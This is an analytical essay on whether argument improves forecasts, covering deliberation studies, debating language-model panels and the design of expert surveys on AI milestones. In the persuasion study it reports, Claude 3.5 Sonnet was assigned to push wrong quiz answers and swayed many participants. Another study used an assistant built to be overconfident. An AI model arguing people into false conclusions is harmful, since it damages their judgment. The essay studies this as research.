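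Deliberative polls already have much of what this test requires. All but three of the 526 people in Dallas stayed to the end, whereas about a third of the persuasion tournament's participants dropped out. The organizers already run the survey twice and recruit a control group, so they would mainly need to add a page of forecasting questions with set dates and wait for the outcomes.

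## When argument changes a forecast, is the new forecast better?

The voters in Dallas changed their minds considerably in one weekend, while forecasts of extinction from AI changed little over four months of argument. Neither result shows whether anyone's judgment improved. Changing a forecast can make it better or worse, and we can only tell which by comparing the old and new forecasts with what happens.

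### Scoring a change of mind

The score for a change of mind is the Brier score of the second estimate minus that of the first. A negative score means the forecast became more accurate.

Suppose five experts forecast whether a government will fall this year. They start at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, argue for an afternoon, and end at 25%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 60%. The table shows how the score of their median changes, on the scale from 0 to 1.

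| | Median | Score if the government falls | Score if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| After | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Change | +10 points | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When a debate makes a panel more confident that a government will fall, the arguments seem useful if it falls and misleading if it survives. The outcome of a single question therefore isn't enough to distinguish a good shift from a lucky one.

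A debate improves a panel's forecast if it moves the forecast closer to the event's true chance, because the expected Brier score worsens with the square of the distance between the two. When a panel moves from 30% to 40%, its expected score improves if the true chance is above 35% and worsens if it is below. Nobody can observe the true chance of a single event, so the evidence has to come from many events.

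Showing that small changes improve forecasts takes many questions. Suppose the panel moves from 30% to 40% on every question, and 40% is always the true chance. The expected gain in its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.10² = 0.01 per question. But the actual score falls by 0.13 or rises by 0.07 each time, so luck can hide the gain. The panel would need nearly 400 independent questions before its average gain was twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Larger moves need fewer questions. If the panel went from 30% to 60% each time and 60% was the true chance, a little over 40 questions would be enough.

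An organizer also needs the same calculation for people who re-estimated without talking. If the debaters' average score falls by 0.03 and the silent group's by 0.02, the argument accounts for 0.01 of the improvement. Tests of the IDEA protocol had no silent group, so this comparison can't be made for it.

### Who moves, and should they?

In the invented panel, the expert at 60% kept her forecast and the other four moved theirs toward it. This helped if she knew something they didn't, but hurt if she was merely stubborn. Exchanging reasons is worthwhile if it moves people who are wrong more often than people who are right.

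In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Gene Rowe and George Wright compared three groups. One simply answered again, one saw the panel's mean or median, and one read other people's reasons without any averages. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a short summary of Delphi research, reports that people who read reasons were the least likely to change their forecasts, but that the changes they did make improved their accuracy, while changes in the other two groups did not.

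That makes sense, because a median gives everyone whose forecast is far from it some reason to change, including the one person who is right. A written reason should mainly persuade people who find it better than their own. Wright and Rowe conclude in their later review, *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, that changing one's mind after a group discussion is most likely to be appropriate when the members differ from each other and the group protects minority opinions.

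But Dalkey's students gained nothing from reading each other's reasons, and a larger recent experiment found no net gain either. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After each answer, participants saw between 6 and 18 other people's earlier answers, each with a written reason. The researchers chose these so that two-thirds disagreed with the participant.

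People changed at most a little over one answer in ten. Bolger and colleagues scored each change from wrong to right as +1 and each change from right to wrong as −1, and the scores roughly canceled out. Corrections outnumbered new errors on most questions, but on one question the arguments mostly persuaded people to switch to the wrong answer.

Changes for the better and for the worse balanced out, so the group became no more accurate, but the listeners apparently had some ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. Most people began with the right answer, so if everyone had been equally likely to switch, most of the switches would have been mistakes. If 65% start out right, for example, the changes balance only when people who are wrong are nearly twice as likely to switch as people who are right. The test was also harsher than a real panel, because people with the right answer always faced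 a majority against them. On a real panel, someone with the right answer to an easy question would normally find that most colleagues agreed with her.

Participants who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but their accuracy improved no more than other people's. But in the geopolitical contest, Mellers and colleagues found that both open-mindedness and frequent updating predicted accuracy. Their 743 forecasters had months of news to respond to, while Bolger's participants had only a page of other people's reasons to respond to. Frequent updaters may also be diligent people who follow the news closely.

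Evidence usually justifies only small revisions. If a forecaster is at 30% and reads a report that is 1.2 times as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it isn't, she should move to 34%. An expert who goes from 10% to 60% after a meeting is acting as if she had heard evidence 13.5 times as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it isn't. Meetings occasionally produce evidence that strong, for instance when somebody notices a misplaced decimal point. Otherwise, a jump of that size is more likely to be a reaction to the people in the room than to the evidence.

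### When the confident members are the accurate ones

Discussion gives extra weight to people who sound sure. In *Wise teamwork* (2021), Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock examined when this helps. In two laboratory studies, 211 teams held 969 face-to-face discussions about numerical questions, and the researchers compared the results with the averages of the members' initial independent answers.

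Discussion was more likely to help in teams whose more accurate members were also more confident, a pattern the researchers call collective calibration. Poorly calibrated teams also ended up with less accurate answers.

Suppose the true value is 100, one member says 110 and another says 150. Their plain average is 130, which has a squared error of 900. If the group gives twice as much weight to the more confident member, its forecast is about 123 when that member said 110, with a squared error of 544, and about 137 when that member said 150, with a squared error of 1,344. Deferring to confidence therefore reduces the squared error by about two-fifths or raises it by about half, depending on whether the more confident member is also the more accurate one.

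This suggests that an organizer who knows that confidence goes with accuracy in her panel could skip the discussion, ask for confidence ratings along with the first estimates, and weight the average by them. The study compared discussion with plain averages, so it doesn't show whether discussion would beat a weighted average. If she doesn't know whether confidence goes with accuracy, she should find out before the group talks, for instance by asking a few questions whose answers she can check. In the aircraft study, experts' ratings of their own knowledge did not predict who did better, so she shouldn't assume that confident specialists are right.

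*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* describes four real sales forecasts made by established work groups using four techniques: letting one member decide, reaching consensus, a structured clash of opposing views, and Delphi. All four techniques beat the average of the members' first forecasts, which were biased. The two largest improvements came from the first round of Delphi and from picking the member judged beforehand to have the best forecast. The first round of Delphi normally comes before any feedback, so argument probably contributed little to that gain. The relationship between confidence and accuracy also varied with the technique, which is another reason not to rely on confidence without testing it.

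### What persuades people and what goes with accuracy

Researchers can separate an argument's persuasiveness from its truth by telling some persuaders to argue for the right answer and others to argue for the wrong one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did this with a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers per question. Most of the 888 quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model released in 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader an answer to push. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

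| Persuader | Quiz takers agreed when it pushed the right answer | Quiz takers agreed when it pushed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

The quiz takers agreed with true claims much more often than false ones, partly because many would have chosen the right answer without any help. Claude's extra persuasiveness helped little on true claims, where there was little room to improve, and did more harm on false ones. People who talked to Claude got about 71% of the answers right, compared with about 75% for those who talked to a person. When advisers are as likely to be wrong as right, a panel is better off with less persuasive ones.

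Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded more people because it expressed more conviction. Its advantage faded over the ten questions, perhaps because quiz takers noticed that some of its advice was bad. Experts on a panel can seldom correct for bad advice this quickly, since they may wait years to learn whether a persuasive colleague was right. The quiz results combine all three kinds of question, so the pattern may differ for forecasts alone.

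Other features that make an argument persuasive have little to do with whether it is correct. Bolger and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted advice more readily when it came with reasons, especially written rather than spoken ones. In their own experiment, giving people three different reasons for each side instead of one made no difference to accuracy.

Advice based on poor reasoning can still improve forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of an AI assistant. One group's assistant was designed to give advice in the style of superforecasters, and another's to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. Both groups were between 24% and 28% more accurate than a third group, whose older assistant gave no numerical forecasts. The gain hardly depended on the quality of the reasoning, so it may have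 come mostly from seeing a model's numbers. However, when the researchers left out one unusual question, the gain rose to 41% with the superforecaster-style assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. With only six questions, a single question can determine whether good reasoning seems to matter.

Forecasters' written explanations are a better guide to sound reasoning. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to score tens of thousands of them from forecasting contests. One 2019 question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster used a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often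 something happens.

Karvetski and colleagues found that, in a contest with 485 forecasters, accuracy correlated with how often people used comparison classes (0.18) and with dialectical complexity (0.20). Dialectical complexity means weighing competing views against each other. Giving more reasons for one side had a weaker correlation with accuracy (0.11), about the same as writing a longer explanation. In data from the Good Judgment Project, the correlations were higher, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity.

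These correlations account for between 3% and 10% of the differences in accuracy between people. They describe forecasters' habits over many questions, so they are weak evidence about whether a particular argument is right. Mentioning comparison classes may also be a sign of other skills that make a forecaster accurate. Forecasters' own reports of using a comparison class, made by ticking a box, had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's reading of the text.

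Longer explanations don't make forecasts much more accurate either. When the project judged some forecasters on whether their explanations followed its training guidelines, they wrote about 21 more words per forecast, but their accuracy improved by only 0.04 standard deviations. Working in a team added about 9 words per forecast and improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations.

The quiz results suggest that conviction persuades people, but good forecasters tend to write explanations that dwell on the case against their own forecast. Organizers therefore have reason to worry that good forecasters may lose arguments to colleagues who sound more certain. This is a guess, because nobody in these contests measured which explanations changed readers' minds. Written explanations at least give readers time to notice whether a confident colleague has considered any similar cases.

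### Language models that argue about forecasts

Language models make some of these experiments much easier. Researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without argument, control what it reads, and repeat this for hundreds of questions. The results may not carry over to people, but they can show which parts of a debate affect accuracy.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 forecast 202 questions independently, then read each other's forecasts and reasons and forecast again. The researchers scored the group's median by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. When all three models had the same background information, the exchange improved the score from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. The typical probability given to the true outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8%.

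The result is fragile because Schneider and Schramm tested four arrangements without adjusting for the number of tests, and the usual adjustment would leave this gain just short of statistical significance. When the three models had different background information, the gain was about the same size but less certain. Forecasts from groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse after the exchange, though the change could be due to chance. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so reading each other's reasons gives them little new information.

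One way around this is to give the copies different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, ran panels of three copies of a small OpenAI model on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In some panels, all the copies read the same documents. In others, every copy read the same half of the documents plus its own share of the rest. The table gives Brier scores on a 0-to-1 scale.

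| Panel of three copies | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Different documents, arguments exchanged | 0.165 |
| Different documents, only numbers exchanged | 0.169 |
| Different documents, no exchange | 0.170 |
| Same documents, arguments exchanged without numbers | 0.165 |
| Same documents, arguments and numbers exchanged | 0.182 |
| No panel: 23.2% for every question | 0.178 |

Argument between copies that had read different documents improved the score by only 0.005, which could be chance. The documents each copy had read beforehand mattered more. The worst panel was an ordinary debate, in which the copies read the same documents and saw each other's probabilities. It did worse than always answering 23.2%, the share of these events that happened. After one round, disagreement in such panels fell by about three-quarters and their errors became almost perfectly correlated, so averaging the three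 forecasts was hardly better than using one.

Li and colleagues conclude that private evidence drives the gain. In the fourth row of the table, however, copies that all read the same documents did just as well when they exchanged arguments but not probabilities. Delphi panelists likewise changed their forecasts for the better when they read reasons without averages. But on another set of 231 questions, hiding the probabilities made almost no difference, while dividing up the documents still helped. Dividing the documents is therefore better supported, though hiding the probabilities is easy to do and might help.

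In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forecast the 2026 soccer World Cup before it was played, including the winners of the 12 tournament groups and the 32 knockout matches. The models forecast alone, then discussed each event in messages of about seven words until they agreed. The models' agreed forecasts were more accurate than the averages of their group's opening forecasts. When combined across groups, the agreed forecasts beat the combined solo forecasts on 31 of the 44 events.

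But the favorites won 35 of the 44, so someone who had given every favorite an 80% chance would have scored a respectable 0.16. If the models were too cautious about favorites at first, a discussion that only made them bolder would have improved their scores, regardless of what they said about soccer. The 44 events also came from a single tournament, and the researchers did not ask the models to forecast again without talking, an easy control that the other two experiments lacked too.

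In the researchers' other tasks, which included estimating the number of disks in a jar, copies of one model again became no more accurate by talking to each other. Groups of different models did become more accurate, and on the jars they did better after talking than after only seeing each other's numbers. Google's model alone beat the mixed group's agreed forecasts on the World Cup and was about as accurate as the betting market. Someone who knew this beforehand could have asked only that model and skipped the discussion, but its results at judging scientific papers, where it had been less accurate than the group, would have given no reason to.

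## How should experts be asked about AI milestones?

Companies, governments and charities ask experts when AI will reach milestones such as passing a difficult test or taking over a kind of work, but AI changes so fast that an expert's knowledge can be out of date within months. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that people can solve, in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3%.

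Fast progress also makes benchmarks obsolete. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, was a standard measure of coding skill at the start of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Expert forecasts of the top score in 2030 would now be of little use.

The people who know most about the next models usually work for the companies that build them, and they have a financial and reputational stake in the answer. But without them, a panel would miss some of the evidence, because the companies keep it private. When METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

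Forecasters can also have a stake in the answer. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute summarized its panel's views on when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary was very different from the full report.

### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

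In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters competed for prize money by predicting outcomes six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of research papers. When pooled, the errors showed no bias in either direction.

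The site's combined forecast did only slightly better than a guess spread evenly across the plausible range. An even guess gets a log score of 0, and higher is better. The combined forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts, perhaps because even the least popular had about 25. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so this record is mainly of historical interest.

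According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people in a later survey predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most were recruited online by the website AI Digest, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
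|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
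| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks without any discussion, though it helped that OpenAI announced much higher scores on several of them around the time of the survey. They did worse on outcomes beyond the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave an outdated figure for OpenAI. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which from the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual revenue.

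People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-range accuracy was not associated with any particular long-range view.

Biosecurity experts underestimated AI progress by more. In a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated how AI might change the risk of a man-made epidemic. Most of the experts expected AI to match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting no earlier than 2030, but a model had already done so in early 2025. The median expert had also said that this ability would raise the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%, so by that estimate the risk was already about five times what the experts thought.

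Some forecasts have overestimated progress, but those errors are smaller. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the numbers in their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI had moved at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

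These results give organizers a reason to invite both people who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. If some panel members had overestimated it, their errors would have partly cancelled the others' errors. We can't tell how much this would have improved the forecasts, because the scores come from different questions.

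### A panel that answers but does not argue

The largest current effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each month they answer five or six questions and explain their answers in writing. For quantities, they usually give a median and a range. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and offers prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

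Panelists answer separately and only once. They can read one another's arguments only afterwards, when the institute publishes the results with an account of the reasons on each side. Murphy and colleagues left out discussion because debate in the 2022 tournament had generally not resolved disagreements. That reason is fair if the aim is agreement but weak if the aim is accuracy, because the tournament could not show whether debate had made anyone more accurate.

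Most of the panel's questions will resolve in 2027 and 2030, but a few forecasts can already be compared with results. In the fourth survey, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, to reach 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed.

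The eighth survey, run from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked about METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)).

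The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would pass 8 hours around September 2027. But the median expert said it would reach 8 hours in 2030, which implies one doubling every 29 to 39 months from 2027 on. Some experts may have expected an abrupt slowdown, and medians of different questions need not agree exactly, but I suspect most experts never compared their two answers. A colleague or a chart could have quickly shown them the mismatch.

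The eighth survey also repeated a question from the first, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months without any debate, whereas four months of debate in 2022 had left similar groups as far apart as before. The 2022 debate was about a different question, though, and the passage of time may explain most of the narrowing, since both groups had watched the same models appear.

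### Did the panels that argued do better?

We can't tell from these records whether debate makes forecasts more accurate. Participants in the 2022 tournament debated for months and gave low probabilities to what AI achieved over the next three years, while respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast several benchmarks almost exactly without debating. But the survey respondents were forecasting only one year ahead, had more recent scores and belonged to a group that expected fast progress. Any of these differences could explain why their forecasts were more accurate.

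LEAP could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. For some surveys, the institute could randomly assign half the experts to discuss their answers in small groups and the other half to reconsider alone, then score both. Five or six questions a month would make about 200 in three years. That would be enough to detect a large gain but, as the arithmetic on changes of mind shows, too few to detect a small one. Many of the answers also depend on the same thing, the general speed of AI progress, which makes a small gain even harder to detect.

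### How much the wording matters

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 of them. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the two dates should be nearly the same.

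Both dates had also moved since a similar survey one year earlier, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. In the group's surveys, researchers gave later dates when asked how likely a milestone was by a given year than when asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability. An organizer who uses only one of these forms may report an expert opinion that depends partly on how the question was worded.

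Wording can even lead experts to give a specific event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. In the 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Among researchers asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, the median was 10%, although this is only one of the ways it could happen. Different groups answered the two questions, so chance may have played a part. The difference may also reflect the conjunction effect that Kahneman and Hertwig argued about.

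LEAP's designers took more care but still had trouble. They dropped a question about AI in school lessons because so many people misread it. Another question asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains that these are different. A panelist should answer 23% if she is sure that progress will be borderline and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. She should also answer 23% if she sees a 23% chance that everybody will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. The institute later corrected the wording of its report.

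A conditional question can mislead in the same way. In the eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed and, if that happened, a 50% chance that the date would be 2050 or earlier. The institute's heading gave 2050 as the median forecast, but together the two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

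### Four questions about one proof

The clearest test of question wording came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, certified it the next day. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Several groups of forecasters had been asked about these problems.

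| Who forecast, and when | What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users, November 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% |
| Metaculus users, June 2026 | AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030; median December 2035 |
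| Opponents in the 2023 adversarial collaboration | AI is responsible for solving a Millennium problem, a Hilbert problem or the Collatz conjecture by 2030 | Skeptics 20%, worried group 10% |

The first row comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the second from *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), a question by the Metaculus user isinlor, and the third from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which only 17 people had answered.

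The proof supports high forecasts, but perhaps not equally on all four questions. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. That sounds like at least substantial assistance, but perhaps not independent work. The proof would also have to appear in a journal to satisfy the third question. Anyone who treated the four questions as one would draw the wrong conclusion about at least one of them.

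If the LEAP question resolves yes for 2027, the median expert's 10% will score 1.62 on the 0-to-2 scale. One question is weak evidence, though, and the experts' written reasons are more instructive. Many who gave low probabilities noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays. Many who gave high probabilities cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. Skeptics dismissed such statements as corporate talk. One mathematician wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative work of this kind, while another panelist singled out the Riemann hypothesis as especially well suited to AI.

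Anyone could look up the two-year rule, but it affects only when the prize is paid. An expert might have put the chance of a proof at 40% and still answered 10% because she doubted the prize would be paid in time. She would then seem to have misjudged AI, even though her lower number reflected how long she expected the committee to take.

### A procedure

Each question should have a date, a source for the answer and a named person or body to settle doubtful cases. Separate questions should cover what AI can do, how much people use it, and what some institution will declare. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, meaning that capabilities grow faster than use. The AI Digest results suggest that people forecast capabilities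 better. Because a benchmark may be useless within two years, the organizer should also say beforehand what will replace it. The organizer can, at no extra cost, ask half the panel for the year a milestone will be reached and the other half for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. The difference shows how far to trust either number. The current figure should appear next to each question with its date. LEAP's panelists were shown that AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the paper that supplied this figure put it at about 4%.

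Fame is a poor guide to choosing experts. Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no link between credentials or colleagues' recommendations and the quality of judgments about uncertain facts. They suggest choosing people who vary in knowledge, age and experience. For AI milestones, the experts should include staff of the leading AI labs, who made up 18% of the experts LEAP aimed to represent but only 8% of those who answered its first survey. A few groups of five, meeting separately, are probably better than one large group, as the Buenos Aires experiment suggested.

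The experts then give a first estimate in private, as all three protocols that Hanea and colleagues compare require. Practitioners of IDEA and SHELF also ask for a range, even for a single probability. Hanea and colleagues think it sensible to expect that asking for a range improves the best guess, but say researchers have not tested this enough.

Next, each expert writes a short explanation, and the organizer circulates the best ones from both sides. Experiments with people and with language models give some support for sending out the reasons before the numbers. The LEAP explanations show why the exchange is worth the small effort, because each side left out something the other thought decisive. Experts who gave high chances for the Millennium problems mostly ignored how rarely anyone had solved one, and those who gave low chances mostly ignored Hassabis's statement.

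The discussion should be short. A facilitator should steer it toward things the group can check, such as what counts as a yes or whether two of a person's forecasts contradict each other, and toward cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. Cruxes are more useful for AI than for most subjects because many will resolve within a year. An expert who expects slow progress could say, for example, what time horizon METR would have to report by next summer for her to change her mind. This step has the least evidence behind it of any in the procedure. Hanea and colleagues know of no study of how facilitators affect such groups, and only a handful that compare meeting in person with meeting remotely. An organizer with little time should cut the discussion first.

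The exercise should also be short, because a new model can change the facts under discussion during one as long as the 2022 tournament. Two weeks is enough for reading, one meeting and a second private estimate. If a major result appears during that time, the organizer should note who answered before it and who answered after. If the panel is large enough, a third of its members should make their second estimate without having discussed anything, so that the organizer can separate the effect of the news from the effect of the discussion.

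The median of the second estimates is the natural combined forecast, since taking the median helped far more in the 2022 tournament than choosing between superforecasters and experts did. Hanea and colleagues advise giving people extra weight only for past accuracy on similar tasks. Few people have a record of forecasting AI yet, though LEAP will produce several hundred such records over the next few years.

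A trend line should appear beside the median forecast, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat one. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the improvement in language models' forecasting scores linearly and projected that the models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November 2026 that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions. But trend lines can be too low or too high. Revenue at the AI companies grew far faster than its recent trend, and SWE-bench scores flattened out before the ceiling that many forecasters expected them to reach. The line is useful for making experts explain their forecasts, since anyone who departs from it should be able to say what will speed progress up or slow it down.

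If Alexander is right, an organizer can add an AI system's forecast cheaply. But he lists conditional forecasting, which means estimating how likely one thing is if another happens, among the abilities still to be tested. The answers to cruxes are conditional forecasts, so people should keep supplying them for now.

Finally, the organizer publishes the first and second estimates and scores both once the outcomes are known. She should also ask the same people again after six months or a year, because even considered views can change quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Before METR's estimate appeared, the most optimistic of them gave a 50% chance that AI would replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all of them expected this to be possible in 2027. Forecasts in such a field are hard to use without their dates.

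### When the camps do not converge

Sometimes the second estimates will be as far apart as the first. Suppose six experts think a milestone will arrive around 2029 and are fairly sure it will come by 2033, while six others think it will arrive around 2050 and almost certainly not before 2040. A ministry that planned around the median of all twelve estimates would be preparing for the late 2030s, a period that nobody on the panel considers likely.

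In such a case, the organizer should report two distributions, each with its own median, range and main reasons. Hanea and colleagues mention this option for experts from different schools of thought, though they say when to use it is still an open question. Disagreement of this size is common in AI. Across LEAP's questions about quantities, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single pooled distribution mixes the two, so a reader who sees a wide range can't tell whether each expert is unsure or the experts confidently disagree.

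The organizer should group experts by their forecasts, since their jobs are a poor guide to what they expect. LEAP found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy specialists. A simple rule would be to report two groups if the first estimates form two clusters and, after the discussion, each group's median still lies outside the middle half of the other group's estimates. The organizer needs to set the rule beforehand, because someone looking for a dispute can split almost any set of forecasts in two.

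Two distributions often make a decision easier. Suppose a government should start a retraining program if there is more than a 20% chance that AI will be able to do a certain job by 2032. If one camp says 75% and the other says 30%, both forecasts justify the program, and the government doesn't need to settle the disagreement. If the second camp says 5%, the government knows that its choice depends on which camp is right, and that it might be worth waiting for a crux that resolves next year.

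The scores can then determine how much weight each camp gets. Suppose the camps start with equal weights, and the fast camp gave such a crux an 80% chance while the slow camp gave it 20%. If it happens, the fast camp should get four times the weight of the slow camp. The weights should not change again for a second result that was bound to follow from the first, such as a high score on a similar test by the same model. If readers want a single number before any cruxes resolve, the report can average the two camps' forecasts, so long as it says that the equal weights are a choice.
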